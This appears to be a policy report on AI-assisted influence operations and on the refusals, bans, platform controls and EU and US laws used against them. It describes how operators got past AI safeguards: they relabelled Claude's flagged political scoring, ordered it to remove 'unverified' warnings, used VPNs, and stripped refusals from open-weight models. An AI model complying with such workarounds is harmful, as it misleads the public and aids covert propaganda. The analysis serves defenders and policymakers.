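Requiring approval can still slow an operator down, but only if somebody reads the drafts. Techlicious reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, approved 93% of permission requests, and that Anthropic warns of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention. This suggests that an operator asked to approve each of 700 posts could soon do so without reading them, although the rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the requests may have been harmless.

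Frequent prompts also burden honest users. Somebody who can't use a keyboard may rely on an agent to take part in the residents' group, and every extra confirmation makes that harder. OpenAI's separate settings for each account could help, because a user could allow posting on one account and still require approval on another.

### What refusals and bans have achieved

The clearest test of a refusal came in October 2025, when the user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan the campaign against Sanae Takaichi, and ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the user asked it to polish a status report, which showed that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. By OpenAI's account, the report broadly followed the original plan but left out a section about Inner Mongolia.

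The refusal denied the operators one model's help but did not stop them. The later request to polish a report was more useful to defenders, because the report named a rare hashtag. Investigators searched for it and found related posts on X, Blogspot, YouTube and Pixiv, a Japanese art site. The videos they found had at most four views. If the user had polished the report on a private model, OpenAI would not have had this lead.

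Refusals work best when the wording of a request makes the harm plain. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT refused an influence operation's requests for inflammatory or personal attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known as "Teacher Li". The operation still got ordinary-looking comments about electricity prices, because nothing in such a comment shows who will post it.

An operator can also hide the purpose of a request. In the Central African Republic, the Russian-speaking operator used Claude to score radio staff partly on their political loyalty. When Claude flagged the political weighting, the operator relabelled it in neutral terms and kept the scores. In a Russian state-media case, Anthropic found that Claude had marked claims as unverified, and that the user told it to remove the warnings and present everything as confirmed. Both users got around Claude's warnings within the same piece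 of work.

Banning an account takes away more than refusing a single request does, but it rarely ends an operation for good. Anthropic closed the Bangladeshi operator's accounts and, expecting him to return, built detectors for his methods. It found the Kenyan campaign through a tip about someone who had come back to OpenAI's service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes another returning operation, probably Russian, which used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video generators. Such an operator can keep using other suppliers after one developer bans it.

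Anthropic's early action against LKM Company produced a better result. Anthropic closed the account and banned the company, then shared the technical identifier that linked about 70 websites. The agency could open another account, but other companies could now recognise the sites it had spent the summer building.

Operators have also got past checks on new customers. Staff of the Iranian propaganda bodies registered for Claude using foreign phone numbers and VPNs, which disguise a user's location. Bot Mutiny notes that the operators of Dark Clark also used VPNs, since OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in Russia. State institutions have the resources to get around these regional blocks, which shut out ordinary Iranians and Russians who want help with homework.

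Stricter refusals would also block some legitimate uses. A council candidate may want fifty versions of a message about the pool, and a model can't easily tell this from a request for posts by the invented residents. A researcher who builds a simulated influence campaign needs a model that will play the propagandist.

### When no developer can intervene

A developer can filter an open-weight model's training data and train it to refuse certain requests, but only before release. After that, the developer can't recall the copies or stop people from using them by closing their accounts, and users can remove the refusals. American officials said the operators of the September 2026 campaigns had removed them in most cases.

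Restricting only the strongest models to hosted access would not fix this. Every influence operation in Anthropic's September report used Haiku, Sonnet or Opus rather than the more capable Fable or Mythos. Writing comments and rewriting news are fairly easy tasks, so an open-weight model can be good enough for them even if it is well behind the best hosted model.

The Chinese law-enforcement teams' reported experiments with open-weight models suggest an organisation preparing to work where no American company can watch it.

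Yet operators with that choice still use hosted models. Both Chinese operations in OpenAI's June 2026 report used ChatGPT through VPNs to criticise American technology, even though Chinese models were available. OpenAI could not determine why. Perhaps the operators preferred ChatGPT's English or already had accounts. Developers of hosted models can therefore still see some of this activity, though they can lose that visibility gradually. If an operation moves its planning to a private model but keeps using ChatGPT for translation, OpenAI can still see the translation requests.

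That leaves developers with an awkward choice. Refusing outright avoids helping the operation but may push it towards a model that nobody monitors. If they keep answering while investigators watch, they can gather more evidence, but they also assist the campaign. Companies usually take a middle course, refusing some requests, answering others and banning the account once they understand what it is doing.

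Governments could restrict future open-weight releases, but not the copies that people have already downloaded. Restrictions would also hurt defensive research. Both simulations of coordinated agents ran on open-weight models, so the researchers could repeat their experiments without needing a company's permission or having the model change halfway through.

### What platforms can withhold

A social media company can act against accounts no matter which model wrote their posts. In the June 2026 case, X appears to have suspended a group of related accounts independently of OpenAI's investigation.

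Identity checks could make accounts harder to replace. Checking a phone number adds only cents to the price of an account, so a check would have to require something scarcer, such as a passport, to be a serious obstacle. But many people have good reasons to post without giving their names. The Chinese user's reports to ChatGPT described how a young woman in China was arrested and interrogated on suspicion of posting a pro-Taiwan tweet. If a platform had held her passport details, anyone who obtained them could have confirmed whether the account was hers.

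Optional checks restrict people less than mandatory ones, but they also protect less. The Chinese operators claimed to have created dozens of accounts copying that of Hui Bo, a government critic. Although his real account carried a verification mark, OpenAI found copies at the top of X's search results. Meta has enrolled nearly 500,000 public figures in a facial-recognition programme against impersonation, according to Tech Edition. This can protect a real politician's face, but it doesn't help against an AI-generated nurse, because there is no real person's face to match.

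Limits on automated posting target the volume of posts. An operation that OpenAI calls "Trolling Stone", which defended a man named Rudnev over a legal case in Argentina, instructed each fake account to post 20 times a day. A limit of ten posts a day per account would have forced it to use twice as many accounts to keep up the same volume. The same limit would not affect the fifty invented residents, who each post twice a day. To restrict them, the platform would have to apply one limit to all fifty together, which would require knowing that the same person controls them.

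A low limit would interrupt bus companies posting delays and newsrooms covering an election. If platforms blocked all software from operating the site, they could shut out researchers who collect public posts and disabled people who post through assistive programs. Schroeder and colleagues add that a personal AI could help people with little time or an unfamiliar language take part in politics, provided they disclose it and don't impersonate anyone. They also warn that genuine grassroots campaigns often arrive in sudden bursts that can look much like a swarm.

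Labels give readers more information about an account while leaving it online. Instagram's "AI creator" label appears on a profile and beside its posts, but creators decide whether to turn it on, as Hill reports in *Instagram tests an ‘AI creator’ badge and leaves it up to creators*. Propagandists have good reason to leave it off, even though honest artists may use it. The label also describes how someone made the content, so it would not reveal that one person runs fifty accounts.

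Facts that the platform records itself are more useful because they do not depend on operators admitting anything. Facebook's public information about "No Bell" Pages showed administrators in Russia and Ukraine, and it also revealed the earlier name of Kenya Watchtower. Showing administrators' locations could also expose exiles who run a Page about their home country, so even a simple location label needs exceptions.

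Schroeder and colleagues propose "AI shields", which would label posts that probably come from a swarm and let each user hide them. Labeling avoids deleting a real person's post by mistake, though a false label could still damage that person's reputation. They acknowledge that swarms could manipulate the shared feedback by approving their own posts and marking opponents as fake.

Operators already try to get platforms to act against their critics. By their own account, the Chinese teams provoked Hui Bo into arguments and then filed thousands of reports accusing him of breaking X's rules. OpenAI could not confirm the reports, but X had restricted his account when investigators looked in November 2025. The teams also forged documents from an American county court to get an account removed, but did not follow through. A platform that suspends people automatically after enough complaints gives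 such teams another way to silence critics.

### European and American law

Schroeder and colleagues doubt that platforms will do enough voluntarily, because fake accounts inflate the activity figures that bring in advertising money. They suggest excluding platforms that fail to comply from advertising markets or app stores. But they warn that a government could use a badly written mandate to punish platforms it dislikes.

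The European Union relies on disclosure and on duties for large platforms. Article 50 of its AI Act requires suppliers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious. Suppliers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must also mark the output in a way that software can detect. Organisations that publish AI-written text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these rules. Generators already on the market may have had longer to add the marks, because the European Commission later proposed an extension for them.

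The Act's general exemption for open-source systems does not cover Article 50, but an anonymous operator who has already removed a model's refusals is unlikely to add a disclosure. The law is easier to enforce against an identifiable business. A regulator could find LKM Company, a French agency with commercial clients, and demand to know why articles by its invented journalists carried no disclosure. Even then, the exception for human review could lead to a dispute over whether anyone at the agency had read them.

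The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* explains that the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess each year how their services could contribute to information manipulation, and to give approved researchers access to data. The Act also entitles users to reasons and an appeal when a platform suspends them, so a real person whom a detector has mistaken for a bot can contest the suspension. It doesn't require platforms to verify everyone's identity or remove every fake account.

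The United States has no comparable law. In 2024 the Federal Election Commission declined to write binding rules for AI-generated campaign material, saying instead that its existing ban on misrepresentation applies whatever the technology. According to The Regulatory Review, that authority covers candidates and their agents but not foreign governments or private firms running personas from abroad. The Justice Department can use sanctions, money-laundering and foreign-agent laws against those governments and firms. In July 2024 it disrupted a Kremlin-backed network that used AI-made personas, but it acts case by case, after investigators have found an operation.

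Several states require automated accounts to disclose that they are automated. California's law defines a bot as an account where all or substantially all of the activity is not the result of a person. An operator who approves each post could therefore argue that the fifty residents are not bots. Human approval, which AI companies treat as a safeguard, might exempt a campaign from the disclosure rule.

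Federal policy has moved against state rules of this kind. The Justice Department set up a task force in January 2026 to challenge state AI laws, and in March the White House recommended against creating a new federal body to regulate AI.

The First Amendment strongly protects anonymous political speech, so it would limit a broader law. A rule that forced every critic of a mayor to register would silence some real residents as well as fake ones. Congress would have more room to act against deception by foreign governments, but platforms would then have to identify foreign accounts, whose operators try to hide where they are from.
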